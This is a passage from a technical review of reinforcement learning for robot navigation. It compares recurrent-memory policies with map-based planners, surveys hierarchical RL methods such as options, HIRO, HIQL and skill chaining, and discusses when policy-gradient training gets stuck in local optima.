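| Pits | 72.7% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| All four | 63.5% | 61.0% | 78.9% |

The overall gain over the LSTM is 15.4 percentage points, but about four fifths of it comes from the stairs, where steps hide much of the terrain and the robot has to remember what it can no longer see. In the mazes, which test dead ends most directly, the gain is only 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues show an LSTM robot looping in a dead-end corridor that the SRU robot left. In a real office with several blocked passages, the LSTM robot likewise went back and forth between two dead ends, while the SRU robot backed out of two and reached the goal. These are individual runs, and judging by the maze results, the average difference is probably smaller.

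### Learned memory against an explicit map

Yang and colleagues also compared the SRU policy with the high-level policy from Lee and colleagues' wheeled-legged robot, which they retrained under the same conditions. That policy receives a local map from a separate mapping program and a list of places the robot has visited. It reached 60.4 per cent of its goals, and the SRU policy reached 78.3 per cent, even though the mapping program covered every direction around the robot. A policy that received its last four camera frames instead of a memory reached 38.2 per cent. Giving that policy an SRU memory raised its success rate to 66.3 per cent.

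The difference grew with the distance travelled. In 60-second episodes, the length used in training, the mapping policy's success dropped sharply beyond 40 m, while the SRU policy stayed above 80 per cent up to 50 m. With 120 seconds, the SRU policy stayed above 70 per cent at distances up to 120 m, while the mapping policy was below 60 per cent at 40 m. In training, every start was within 30 m of its goal in a straight line.

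The mapping policy kept only about the last 20 m of its path. In a corridor about 30 m long, it no longer had a record of one end by the time it reached the other, so it drove back and forth. The comparison is therefore evidence against short, fixed records of the past, and weaker evidence against maps in general. Yang and colleagues did not test a global planner that kept everything the robot had seen on one growing map, which would have retained the whole corridor. They also did not measure how much of the difference came from the delay in mapping, so that part of their argument is plausible but unproven.

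### When the better memory went unused

The SRU needed more than plain PPO to achieve these results. With PPO alone, it reached 65.7 per cent, only 3.9 points more than the LSTM. In the landmark test, the network had taken much longer to learn to remember positions than to remember the order of events. Yang and colleagues think the navigation policy soon settles on a strategy that uses only the easier kind of memory, and that later updates do not change this. Such a strategy would be a local optimum.

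Their remedy is deep mutual learning, which trains two policies together and penalises each for differing from the other. This raised the SRU policy from 65.7 to 78.9 per cent but the LSTM policy only from 61.8 to 63.5. A second technique, which switches off the same random part of the network throughout an episode, added less than two points. With standard training alone, the SRU would have shown little benefit. Yang and colleagues' results support both the claim that better memory helps and the critics' claim that RL can get stuck.

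The policy's success also depended on what went into its memory. Its attention layers weight the parts of the depth image by their relevance to the robot's movement and goal. When Yang and colleagues replaced these layers with simple averaging, success fell from 78.9 to 50.5 per cent, a larger drop than when they replaced the SRU with an LSTM.

### Giving the goal only once

*GUIDE* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also moves goal tracking into the policy. Its small four-legged robot receives the goal's relative position once, at the start, and then has to keep track of it, whereas Yang and colleagues' robot needs a localisation module to update that position.

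Its policy uses depth images and the robot's own joint and motion sensors, and has two recurrent memories. Ten times a second, it sets a speed and turning rate, which a separate controller converts into leg movements. During training, part of the network also predicts the current position of the goal, the position of the start and the robot's speed, and the simulator supplies the correct answers. The policy uses these predictions to choose its actions. The critic, the network that estimates values during training, receives an overhead map of the obstacles and of the area the robot has explored. The robot does not need the critic or this map after training.

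In simulation, the policy reached 99.9 per cent of its goals within 60 seconds in cluttered areas and easy mazes, and 99.6 per cent in hard mazes. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by 0.2 to 0.3 m on average. Supplying the true position at every step improved the results only slightly. Without the motion readings that arrive 200 times a second, the robot lost track of the goal and almost never reached it.

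Wang and colleagues also trained an SRU policy on their terrain and gave it the true goal position throughout. It reached 96.2 and 93.6 per cent of the goals in the easy and hard cluttered areas, and it did worse than GUIDE in the mazes too. When it failed, it tended to cycle between neighbouring dead ends, as Yang and colleagues' LSTM had. GUIDE has a different memory, but it also had other help in training, including the prediction task and a reward for progress along the maze's corridors, so the comparison does not show which of these stopped the cycling.

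The mazes also limit what the 99.6 per cent can show. They contain no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. A robot that keeps the wall on its right will eventually visit every corridor of such a maze without remembering anything. It might take longer than the 22 seconds GUIDE averaged in the hard mazes, but Wang and colleagues did not include such a robot. The same rule can fail on streets, because they form loops.

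On the real robot, Wang and colleagues ran ten trials in each of four settings, with paths of up to 56.1 m. The robot stopped when it estimated it was within 0.2 m of the goal, but on average it was 0.2 to 0.3 m away. In tight spaces, it sometimes missed openings it could have passed through, perhaps because its camera has a narrow view. Wang and colleagues leave larger areas to future work.

### Better memory without better exploration

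The argument so far suggests that a robot with a better memory should explore better. Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remember Where You Walk* and got mixed results. Their four-legged robot has no target location. It has 70 seconds to visit as many cells as possible in a 10 by 10 m maze, and a single policy both chooses the direction and controls the joints.

The memory is a grid of 50 by 50 squares aligned with the maze, each covering 0.2 by 0.2 m and holding three learned numbers. At every step the policy rewrites only the squares within a 1 by 1 m window around the robot. The other squares do not change, so the robot keeps what it stored in one corner while it explores another. An LSTM, by contrast, updates its entire memory at every step. During training, an extra network has to reconstruct the maze's walls from what the policy has stored.

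Magnus and colleagues compared this grid with an LSTM, an SRU and two policies that see only the last ten observations, all trained with the same wall-reconstruction task. Only the grid's reconstruction of the maze improved substantially during an episode. Its error fell from 0.33 to 0.1, less than a third of any other design's error. Yet all five designs visited a similar share of the maze, between 65.4 and 82.8 per cent. The grid policy spread its visits more evenly but did not clearly cover more of the maze.

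Magnus and colleagues conclude that their mazes are small enough for a robot to explore well by reacting to its surroundings. They expect memory to matter more in larger places, which is reasonable but untested. Their result also means that a high success rate in the other maze experiments does not by itself show that a policy remembers the maze.

The real-world test was modest. The robot explored a 5 by 5 m maze. A camera about eight metres above the ground supplied its position, and a program generated its view of the terrain from wall positions the researchers had measured beforehand. The grid also has a fixed size, so exploring an area of unknown size would require a way to extend or shift it.

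This memory is close to a map, because it has a square for every place and the policy writes to the square where the robot is. The remaining differences from a conventional system are that the network learns what to write and that no search algorithm runs on the map. This leaves open whether the network does something like a search internally.

### From tens of metres to a city

These policies have handled routes of tens of metres. Yang and colleagues have the best distance results for a single policy, at just over 100 m, and by "long-range" they mean routes well beyond the camera's 10 m range. Even they expect that navigation over kilometres or hours would probably need a global map or some other addition, because a recurrent memory fades exponentially.

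About one run in five also fails, in randomly generated environments of the same four types as in training. If a policy has a 70 per cent chance of completing each 120 m stretch, and the stretches are independent, it has about a 6 per cent chance of completing eight in a row, or 960 m. This estimate is rough because a robot that fails may be able to recover. Francis and colleagues' planner-guided robot completed 57.3 per cent of simulated routes of up to 1,000 m, but it had a floor plan.

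The objection about access to a map is harder to answer, because a robot cannot remember a dead end it has never seen. A wrong turn in a 10 by 10 m maze wastes a few seconds, but a robot that follows the wrong bank of a river through a city may have to go back several kilometres to the last bridge. The robot may learn from other cities where bridges tend to be, but it cannot learn the location of a particular bridge in a new city that way.

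A fair test at city scale would therefore have to give the learned policy and the planner the same information. In one comparison, neither would start with a map, and the planner would build its own from the robot's sensors. In another, both would have the same street map, which the policy would take as input and the planner would search with A*. The test cities should be new to both systems and include rivers, railway lines and fenced areas that make the straight line to the goal misleading. Both systems would need a position estimate with realistic errors.

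The policy would also have to train on much longer routes. Yang and colleagues' training episodes contain 300 decisions, while a 5 km trip at walking pace, about 1 m per second, contains some 25,000 at the same decision rate. The results should separate first visits to a dead end from repeat visits, because only the repeats are failures of memory. Distinguishing an 80 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 runs per system. At 5 km each, those runs add up to 1,000 km of driving per system, so most of the test would have to take place in simulation.

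## The case for learned hierarchies, and why they are hard to train

A 5 km trip with 25,000 decisions is far longer than anything the single policies above had to handle. If the robot instead picks an intermediate target every 25 steps, and a second policy controls the steps in between, it chooses only 1,000 targets over the whole trip. PRM-RL does something similar, but it needs a floor plan to find its waypoints. Supporters of hierarchical RL want the agent to learn its own subgoals, learn how to reach them, and then plan over them.

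Most of the problems in this section are local optima in training, where the agent settles on a poor division of the work or never finds the reward. A local minimum in space comes up once, in the reward for a lower-level policy.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea its standard form. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of an RL task.) They define an option as a sub-behaviour with three parts:

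- a start set, which contains the states where the agent may choose the option;
- a policy, which selects the actions while the option runs;
- an ending rule, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

One of their examples is a robot that docks with its battery charger. The robot may start the option wherever the charger is in sight, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, so the policy only has to work near the charger. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer behaviours in the same way.

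Q-learning needs only a small change to work with options. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′. The update is then

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where r is the reward collected on the way, discounted back to the start of the option, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. If an option takes 10 steps to cross a room and ends in a state worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the target is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. News of the goal crosses the whole room in one update. In the earlier corridor example, it moved back one cell per run.

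Sutton and colleagues showed this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of moves go in a wrong direction. They wrote eight options by hand, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. They gave the program an accurate model of where each option ends. With the goal in a hallway, a planner that used only these options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of updates, while one that used single moves had accurate values only for cells within two moves of the goal. When the agent had to learn by trial and error, the options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even in the first episode.

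Sutton and colleagues point out that this was a favourable case because the goal lay exactly where some of the options ended. The researchers had also done the hardest part themselves by choosing the hallways as subgoals.

### How 1,000 steps become 40 decisions

If the robot chooses a subgoal every 25 steps, it makes 40 high-level decisions over 1,000 steps. Four possible moves at each step give about 10⁶⁰² sequences of moves, while eight possible subgoals at each decision give about 10³⁶ sequences of subgoals. That is still far too many to try at random, so the robot needs learned values to guide it, but those values have to propagate back through 40 decisions instead of 1,000.

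The hierarchy also helps an agent that plans with a learned model. Such a model predicts each new state from its own previous prediction, so errors build up. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical RL, explains that a model of whole options covers the same number of steps with fewer predictions. This reduces the build-up but does not remove it, because the option models also contain errors.

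A hierarchy does not automatically reduce the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 at the start. If each option lasts 25 steps, the update for options multiplies by 0.99²⁵, or 0.78, at every decision, and 40 decisions give the same 0.00004. Some programs discount only once per high-level decision, as Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) do in the high-level update in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* The reward is then worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, which makes it much easier to detect. But for a reward at the end, raising γ to about 0.9996 per step has the same effect and needs no hierarchy.

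### What Sutton and LeCun propose

Richard Sutton, the first author of the 1999 paper, now proposes an agent that creates its own options throughout its life. He calls the design OaK, for "options and knowledge". An announcement of one of his talks by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, lists five steps:

1. The agent constructs a new feature, meaning a property of its situation that it can detect.
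2. It sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns a policy that solves the problem.
4. It learns a model of what following this policy leads to.
5. It plans with the model.

For a robot, the feature might be standing in a doorway. The policy would take the robot to a doorway, and the model would predict where the robot ends up and how long the trip takes. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Sutton argued in a lecture that the world is too big for engineers to supply the necessary abstractions in advance, so the agent has to discover them while it runs.

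OaK is a research programme that has not yet been shown to work on long tasks. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a talk abstract from a Canadian AI institute, presents it as one way to build agents that learn continually and plan. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from a venture capital firm, reports that Sutton and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

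Yann LeCun, another prominent advocate of hierarchical planning, relies more on a learned model of the world. In his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the agent learns to predict an abstract description of what will happen and uses these predictions to search for actions that lead to its goal. In the hierarchical version, a higher level plans in coarse steps, and the results it predicts become subgoals for the level below. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that how to split a task into subgoals is still an open problem in the JEPA proposal.

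Planning over several learned options also requires the agent to predict where each one will end, because the next starts from there. A planner with a floor plan largely avoids this problem. Klissarov and colleagues compare three ways to represent where an option ends. A model of every possible end state and its probability is the most informative but needs the most computation. A model of the average end state is easier to learn, but if an option ends at the left door half the time and at the right door otherwise, the average may lie inside the wall between them. The third way is to group similar states into points on a graph, with options as the connections. An ordinary planner can search this graph, but the graph doesn't record exactly where in a group the robot will be.

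### Two levels of policy, online and offline

HIRO, which Nachum and three other researchers introduced in 2018, is a well-known example of a two-level agent that learns from its own trials. Its lower-level policy is goal-conditioned, so a single network can pursue any subgoal it receives. In the version that Nachum and colleagues tested in 2019, it controls a simulated four-legged robot:

1. Every 10 steps, the upper-level policy outputs a subgoal as a displacement, such as 3 m east and 1 m north.
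2. At every step, the lower-level policy receives the robot's state and the subgoal and sets the forces at the joints. Its reward is minus the straight-line distance to the subgoal.
3. The upper-level policy receives the sum of the task's own rewards over those 10 steps.
4. Both policies learn values from stored experience by temporal-difference learning.

The lower-level reward can create a local minimum in space if the subgoal is behind a wall. The upper-level policy therefore has to learn to place subgoals where the robot can reach them directly, first beside the wall and then behind it. It can learn this because its reward comes from the task, not from the distance to the subgoal.

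*HIQL* (2023) uses two levels for offline RL, in which the agent learns only from recorded experience. It first learns a single value function for travelling from any state to any goal. The upper-level policy then learns to propose a state a fixed number of steps ahead, and the lower-level policy learns which action leads towards it. Both learn by imitating the recordings, with more weight on the choices that the value function rates highly. The proposed state is a compressed list of numbers, which is easier to output than a camera image.

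The split can help even though both policies use the same values, because the upper-level policy compares options whose values differ more. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, as in the earlier example, a single step changes the value by less than 0.004, while a subgoal 25 steps closer raises it from 0.366 to 0.471. The upper-level policy's options therefore differ by up to about 0.1, some 28 times the effect of a single step. The lower-level policy only needs estimates for a subgoal 25 steps away, which are usually more accurate. But the upper-level policy still relies on estimates for the distant goal, and if those are wrong by more than 0.1, it will choose bad subgoals.

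### The lower level changes while the upper level learns

HIRO's upper-level policy has to learn the effects of its goals while those effects keep changing, because the lower-level policy is also learning. Early in training, the upper-level policy may set a goal of 3 m north, and the untrained lower-level policy may move the robot 1 m east instead. The stored experience then links the goal of 3 m north with whatever reward the robot found in the east. Once the lower-level policy learns to go north when given that goal, the old record becomes misleading.

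To address this, HIRO replaces the recorded subgoal with one that would make the current lower-level policy most likely to take the recorded actions, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it. In the example, the new subgoal would be something like 1 m east. The recorded movement and reward stay the same, so the upper-level policy can keep learning from old trials. A later method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, also relabels subgoals in hindsight, which lets its lower-level policy learn without a distance reward.

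In the 2019 tests, HIRO learned to succeed on four tasks in which the robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor or push blocks, while ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps. This comparison does not show how much the relabelling contributed, because HIRO differs from a single-level agent in several other ways.

A more cautious remedy is to train one level at a time. The lower-level policies can learn first, from recorded data or while a random upper level runs them, and then stay fixed. This gives the upper level a stable problem to solve, but the lower-level policies can no longer improve if its task turns out to require it.

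Klissarov and colleagues report that the start sets of options can also keep shrinking. Suppose the agent learns where an option works by recording its successes and failures. After a few early failures in one corner, the agent stops using the option there, so the option's policy gets no more practice in that corner and never improves there. One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for trying an option where practice is likely to improve it.

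### Subgoals that the robot cannot reach

An upper-level policy can propose a place inside a wall or on a table. It may eventually learn to avoid such proposals, but until then both levels waste trials on them. HIQL reduces this risk by training its upper-level policy to propose states like those that came later in the recordings. HIQL can still combine experience wrongly, for instance if two rooms look alike.

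Skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues explain in detail, makes reachability part of the definition of a subgoal. The agent begins with an option that ends at the final goal and learns which states this option usually succeeds from. Those states become the subgoal of a second option, whose starting states become the subgoal of a third. The chain grows backwards until it includes the robot's starting state. To do the task, the agent runs the options in the reverse of the order it learned them, and each should leave the robot in a state where the next can take over.

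The regions come from a classifier, which may be wrong in places the agent has rarely visited. The agent therefore estimates its uncertainty. It is optimistic when deciding whether to try an option, so that it collects data where it is uncertain, and pessimistic when setting a subgoal, so that it aims for places where the next option will probably work. Researchers have used variants of the method for robotic surgery and for handling objects. The method's main limitation is that somebody or something has to reach the goal once before the first option can learn anything.

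### Options that last one step or never end

Choosing the subgoals by hand or fixing their length at 10 steps avoids the difficult question of when an option should stop. The option-critic method tries to learn this from the task's reward, along with the rest of the hierarchy. It compares the estimated value of continuing with the current option to the average value of choosing again. Where choosing again is better, it raises the probability that the option ends.

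Many options learned this way shrink to a single step, and the hierarchy disappears. There is no theoretical reason for them to last longer, because single actions are enough to produce the best possible policy and an agent with exact values loses nothing by reconsidering at every step. The opposite also happens, when the agent uses one option for the entire episode. Both outcomes count as local optima here if they leave the agent with a poor policy that further training does not improve. They can also occur in agents that perform their training task well, in which case the only failure is that the agent has not learned any reusable parts.

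The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty for switching options. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent keeps its current option unless switching would improve its expected return by more than 0.05. If the penalty is too low, the options still collapse to single steps, and if it is higher than any possible gain from switching, the first option runs to the end. The right value depends on the task and the size of its rewards, and Klissarov and colleagues consider a more general solution an open problem.

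### Subgoals that exclude the best route

An agent that can only choose from a fixed set of options may be unable to follow the best route. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room, no plan made only of options that lead to hallways could end at the goal. A learning agent with only those options sometimes reached it, because random slips took it there as it moved between hallways. In the long run, it did worse than agents that could also choose single moves.

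Adding the single moves back solves the problem in principle, since the agent can then do anything it could do without options. In this example, planning also stayed nearly as fast. The single moves spread values from the goal to the nearest hallway, and the hallway options spread them from room to room. After four rounds of planning, every cell had nearly the right value. But having more choices can slow an agent down. Sutton and colleagues cite work in which adding options made planning slower, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that badly chosen options can make exploration far worse than having none.

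The agent can also interrupt an option when a better choice becomes available. At each step it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and it switches if continuing is worse. For example, a robot heading for a doorway could turn off towards a goal it passes. Sutton and colleagues proved that, with fixed options and correct values, interrupting never gives a worse result than waiting for each option to end. But while the options are still being learned, free interruption encourages them to collapse to single steps, which the deliberation cost is supposed to prevent.

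A hierarchy typically lets an agent learn from less experience but lowers the best performance it can achieve. Klissarov and colleagues regard this loss as part of the tradeoff, and give the example of a learned skill for opening doors. The skill saves the agent from working out the movements each time, but it fails on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push.

### Finding good subgoals before finding reward

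An agent would normally use the reward to learn which subgoals are useful, but on a long task it may need good subgoals to find any reward at all. Feudal methods, in which an upper-level "manager" sets goals for a lower-level "worker", have this problem. If the reward is so rare that the manager learns nothing from it, the manager's goals are arbitrary, and the worker may practise behaviour that does not help.

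Some methods therefore look for subgoals in the structure of the environment. They may pick out bottlenecks such as doorways, which many routes pass through. Others train a set of skills to be as different from each other as possible. In DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), a program chooses a skill z at random, and a classifier q then tries to recognise the skill from the state s that the robot reaches. The skill's reward is

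log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. With eight equally likely skills, a state that tells the classifier nothing earns 0, while one that lets it identify the right skill with 90 per cent confidence earns about 2. The robot thus learns to go to different places with different skills before anyone has given it a task.

Skills that differ from one another are not necessarily useful, though. The classifier can often distinguish them after very small movements, so the robot gains little reward by going farther. Later methods reward larger changes in state or skills whose effects are easier to predict. Klissarov and colleagues describe these methods as improvements but note that many skills still work only in the places where the robot learned them.

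Deep skill graphs, which extend skill chaining, let the agent pick new places to explore and build chains of options between them. The graph tends to grow towards parts of the environment where the agent has little experience. The agent can search this graph for a route as a planner would search a roadmap, but it must first visit the places itself to build the graph.

Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one. If, for example, discovery takes a million steps and saves 100,000 steps on each later task, it reduces the total only after the tenth later task. A robot that works in one building for years may well do more tasks than that, but a benchmark with a single maze and a fixed goal offers little opportunity to reuse a hierarchy.

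### Is it the hierarchy that helps?

HIRO's large advantage over single-level agents seems to support learned hierarchies. To find the cause of this advantage, Nachum and colleagues separated the benefits that researchers usually claim for hierarchies. An upper-level policy makes fewer decisions, which might make learning easier. It also chooses subgoals rather than joint forces, which might make values easier to estimate. Either feature could instead help by improving exploration, because the robot moves towards one place for several steps rather than twitching its joints at random.

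In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary single-level policy alongside HIRO. This "shadow" agent took 70 per cent of its training data from its own trials and 30 per cent from HIRO's, so it benefited from HIRO's exploration but not from its two levels. It also used multi-step returns, in which the learning target adds up the actual rewards over the next few steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. With three-step returns, the shadow agent came close to HIRO on all four tasks, with a slight drop on the U-shaped maze.

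Nachum and colleagues then replaced HIRO with single-level agents that had better ways to explore. One method, Explore & Exploit, trains one policy on the task's reward and another to reach random places. Every few steps, the program randomly picks which policy controls the robot, with a 20 per cent chance of picking the exploring one. The other method trains five policies on the task's reward and switches between them at random. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell behind on a maze with a block to push, and the set of five policies fell behind on a task where the robot must push an obstacle aside.

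| Claimed benefit | What Nachum and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Learning from several steps at once | Helps, but multi-step returns give a single-level agent the same benefit |
| Learning about subgoals and not joint forces | No important effect |
| Exploring in one direction for several steps | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Exploring by heading for places | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

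These results change what we can conclude about RL from HIRO's success. The single-level policy could represent the right behaviour and could learn it once the data contained good examples. It did not produce those examples on its own, so its training got stuck at a poor policy, like that of the robot at the wall, whose trials never include a drive round the end. Better exploration solved the problem here without any planning over subgoals. A 2008 analysis by Jong, Hester and Stone, which Nachum and colleagues cite, also found that exploration was a key benefit of options and that most of the remaining gain came from reusing stored experience.

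The study covered only four tasks with one simulated robot, and the upper-level policy always made decisions at fixed intervals. It did not test whether learned subgoals help with new tasks, which is one of the main arguments for them. Its subgoals were also horizontal displacements, which already suit navigation. One part of the structure did matter, because performance dropped in both HIRO and Explore & Exploit when a single network had to serve as both policies.

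In offline RL, agents learn from a fixed dataset, so better exploration cannot explain a benefit from hierarchy. If a two-level agent such as HIQL outperforms a single-level one on the same data, the benefit must come from how it learns from that data, for instance from the larger value differences between distant subgoals. The 2019 findings therefore do not settle whether hierarchies help when the data is already good enough.

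### Subgoals inside a network trained to predict

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network on recordings of other agents to predict what they would do next, then looked for subgoals inside the network. The recorded agents had to visit coloured places in a particular order while avoiding walls and places of other colours. Some moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels.

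The network for the grid was a transformer, the type behind most language models. Its layers each read and change a shared list of numbers as they process a sequence. Kobayashi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the agent's current subgoal from these numbers, and their confidence rose as the agent's movements revealed where it was going. The network had learned to infer a destination many moves away in order to predict the next move.

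The researchers could also control the destination. They trained one small matrix U for each colour and used it to change the list of numbers e in the middle of the network:

e ← e + Ue

When the researchers used the matrix for blue, the network produced the moves that led to the blue location. By switching matrices in the right order, they got it to complete sequences that were longer than any in its training data and in new orders. Up to this point, they had to supply the correct subgoals themselves.

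They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the matrices without labels. It outputs a short code z, from which it computes the matrix, and a switch β between 0 and 1:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ is a newly proposed code. The old code stays in use when β is near 0, and z̃ replaces it when β is near 1. The code works like the choice of an option, and β like the rule for ending it. During this training, the metacontroller had access to each full recording, so it could use later moves to infer what the agent had been trying to do. It learned to switch almost exactly when the agent changed its subgoal, although its training did not directly penalise frequent switching.

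This worked only when the original network stayed fixed. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and then kept the same code, so one option again lasted the whole episode.

For the final test, the researchers used RL on new tasks with longer sequences of places. The agent received a single reward, only if it visited all the places in the right order. Ordinary RL on the network's individual actions failed, because random variation in those actions completed the task only about once in a million attempts. The researchers then used RL to choose the codes, while the switch controlled when a new code was chosen. This method, which they call internal RL, reached a high success rate. None of the alternatives they tried, including an earlier hierarchical method, learned the tasks within a million episodes.

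One of these alternatives, which also let RL choose codes but had to choose a new one at every step, bears on Nachum and colleagues' conclusion. It completed the tasks fairly often at the start of training, so it had enough successful trials to learn from, yet it did not learn the tasks. That suggests that making fewer decisions helped with learning as well as exploration, because it is easier to work out which of a few choices led to the reward. The evidence is not conclusive, since this version of the metacontroller had also trained without a working switch and may have learned less useful codes. The tasks also differ, and a single reward after a whole series of subgoals makes it harder to tell which choices mattered.

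The approach avoids several of the difficulties above. The lower level no longer changes while the upper level learns, the codes correspond to places that agents reached, and the agent does not need reward to find them. But the recordings already contained the subgoals, because they showed agents that were good at visiting coloured places. The new tasks only combined the same kinds of subgoal in longer and different orders. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about such controlled environments. Their method would help a robot in a new city if its recordings already contained the necessary subgoals, such as looking for a bridge when a river blocks the way. They did not test whether an agent could discover a subgoal that no agent in its training data had pursued.

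## Whether training gets stuck in local optima

Nachum and colleagues' single-level robots could represent the right behaviour but did not find it on their own. With policy-gradient methods, gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if the policy has separate parameters for every state, training uses exact gradients, and episodes can start in any state. Critics generalise from failures like the robots' and claim that RL converges only to locally good policies, which is false in this idealised setting. Without these conditions, gradient ascent can stop at a worse policy, and even with them it can take impractically long.

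In this section, a local optimum is a setting of the parameters, reached in training, that no small change improves. Researchers often use the term more loosely for any run that stops improving too soon. Local minima in space come up only in the experiments with obstacles and mazes.

### Irpan's complaint and Tessler's reply

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, popularised the complaint that training gets stuck in local optima. He argues that even with a good reward, training often settles on poor behaviour because it explores too little. One of his examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for forward speed. In one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that at first, falling forward earned more than standing still, and that a hard push then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the robot flipped consistently,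 sliding on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running.

Luck also mattered. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed.

Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms and highly parallel training now consistently find good solutions. He also cited methods that are better at escaping bad local optima. He considers deep RL to work once few runs fail because of an unlucky seed.

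A method can pass that test and still finish below the best possible policy every time. Irpan accepts that a local optimum may be good enough if it beats the human baseline. The two essays therefore disagree mainly about how often training fails. Neither can show whether a failed run had reached a local optimum or was only improving very slowly. The theory is more useful for making that distinction.

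### What the gradient depends on

The cleanest results concern a policy stored as a table, with one number θ(s, a) for every action in every state. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

For such a table, the policy gradient has a simple form, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) derive in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*:

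∂J/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the robot spends in state s. J and A are the expected return and the advantage, as before.

The product is close to zero if the robot rarely visits the state, rarely tries the action, or gains almost no advantage from it. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good. The advantage also depends on what the robot does afterwards, so turning sideways at the wall gains little if the robot turns back two steps later.

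### Why a non-concave objective can still have no false summit

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which requires taking a detour at each of two successive corners. If it takes the detours with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂, its expected return is p₁p₂. The return is 0 if it never takes the detours, 1 if it always takes them, and 0.25 if it takes each one half the time. The expected return is therefore not concave in p₁ and p₂, because a concave function would give the halfway policy at least 0.5, the average of 0 and 1.

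This surface is also flat at p₁ = p₂ = 0, where changing either probability alone doesn't raise the expected return because the robot still misses the other detour. If half the training episodes start at the second corner, the expected return becomes ½p₁p₂ + ½p₂. Its slope in p₂ is ½(1 + p₁), which is at least ½, so p₂ rises. The slope in p₁ is ½p₂, so p₁ then rises too, and the robot learns the route backwards from the goal.

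Agarwal and colleagues proved the more general result that the value of every state converges to its optimum if the policy is a softmax table, the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and training episodes can start in any state.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) explains such results through policy iteration, a classical method that improves one decision at a time. If a policy is not optimal, then in at least one state a different action would be better, even if the robot followed its old policy afterwards. As long as the robot visits that state, shifting some probability to the better action raises the return. With a full table, there is therefore always a small change that improves a policy that is not optimal.

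### Gradient domination and the starting distribution

An uphill direction might still be so shallow that training hardly moves. Gradient domination rules this out by bounding how far a policy can be from the best one when its gradient is small. For a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues show that

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · D · G(π)

The left side is the shortfall in value for episodes that begin in states drawn from ρ, the distribution the designer cares about. G(π) is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for a move towards any other policy. If G is zero and D is finite, the policy is optimal.

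D measures how poorly the starting states of training episodes cover the best policy's route. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time the best policy spends there divided by the probability that a training episode starts there. D is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a corridor where 0.1 per cent of episodes start, D is at least 100. If no episode starts in the corridor, D is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

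In a simulator, it is easy to train from many parts of the map because the program can place the robot anywhere. A real robot usually starts where its last run ended, unless somebody moves it.

The softmax function adds another way for the gradient to shrink. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a single choice between several actions, where the gradient is at least as large as the shortfall times the probability of the best action. After t updates, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bound is 100 times larger.

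An example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 illustrates the problem. In one run, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. In the other run, the first two probabilities are swapped. The second-best action then starts out more likely than the best one, and its probability grows faster because each update is proportional to the action's current probability. Once the policy almost always takes the second-best action, the best action earns only 0.1 more and is almost never taken, so training needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from this policy, even with exact gradients.

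### When convergence takes exponential time

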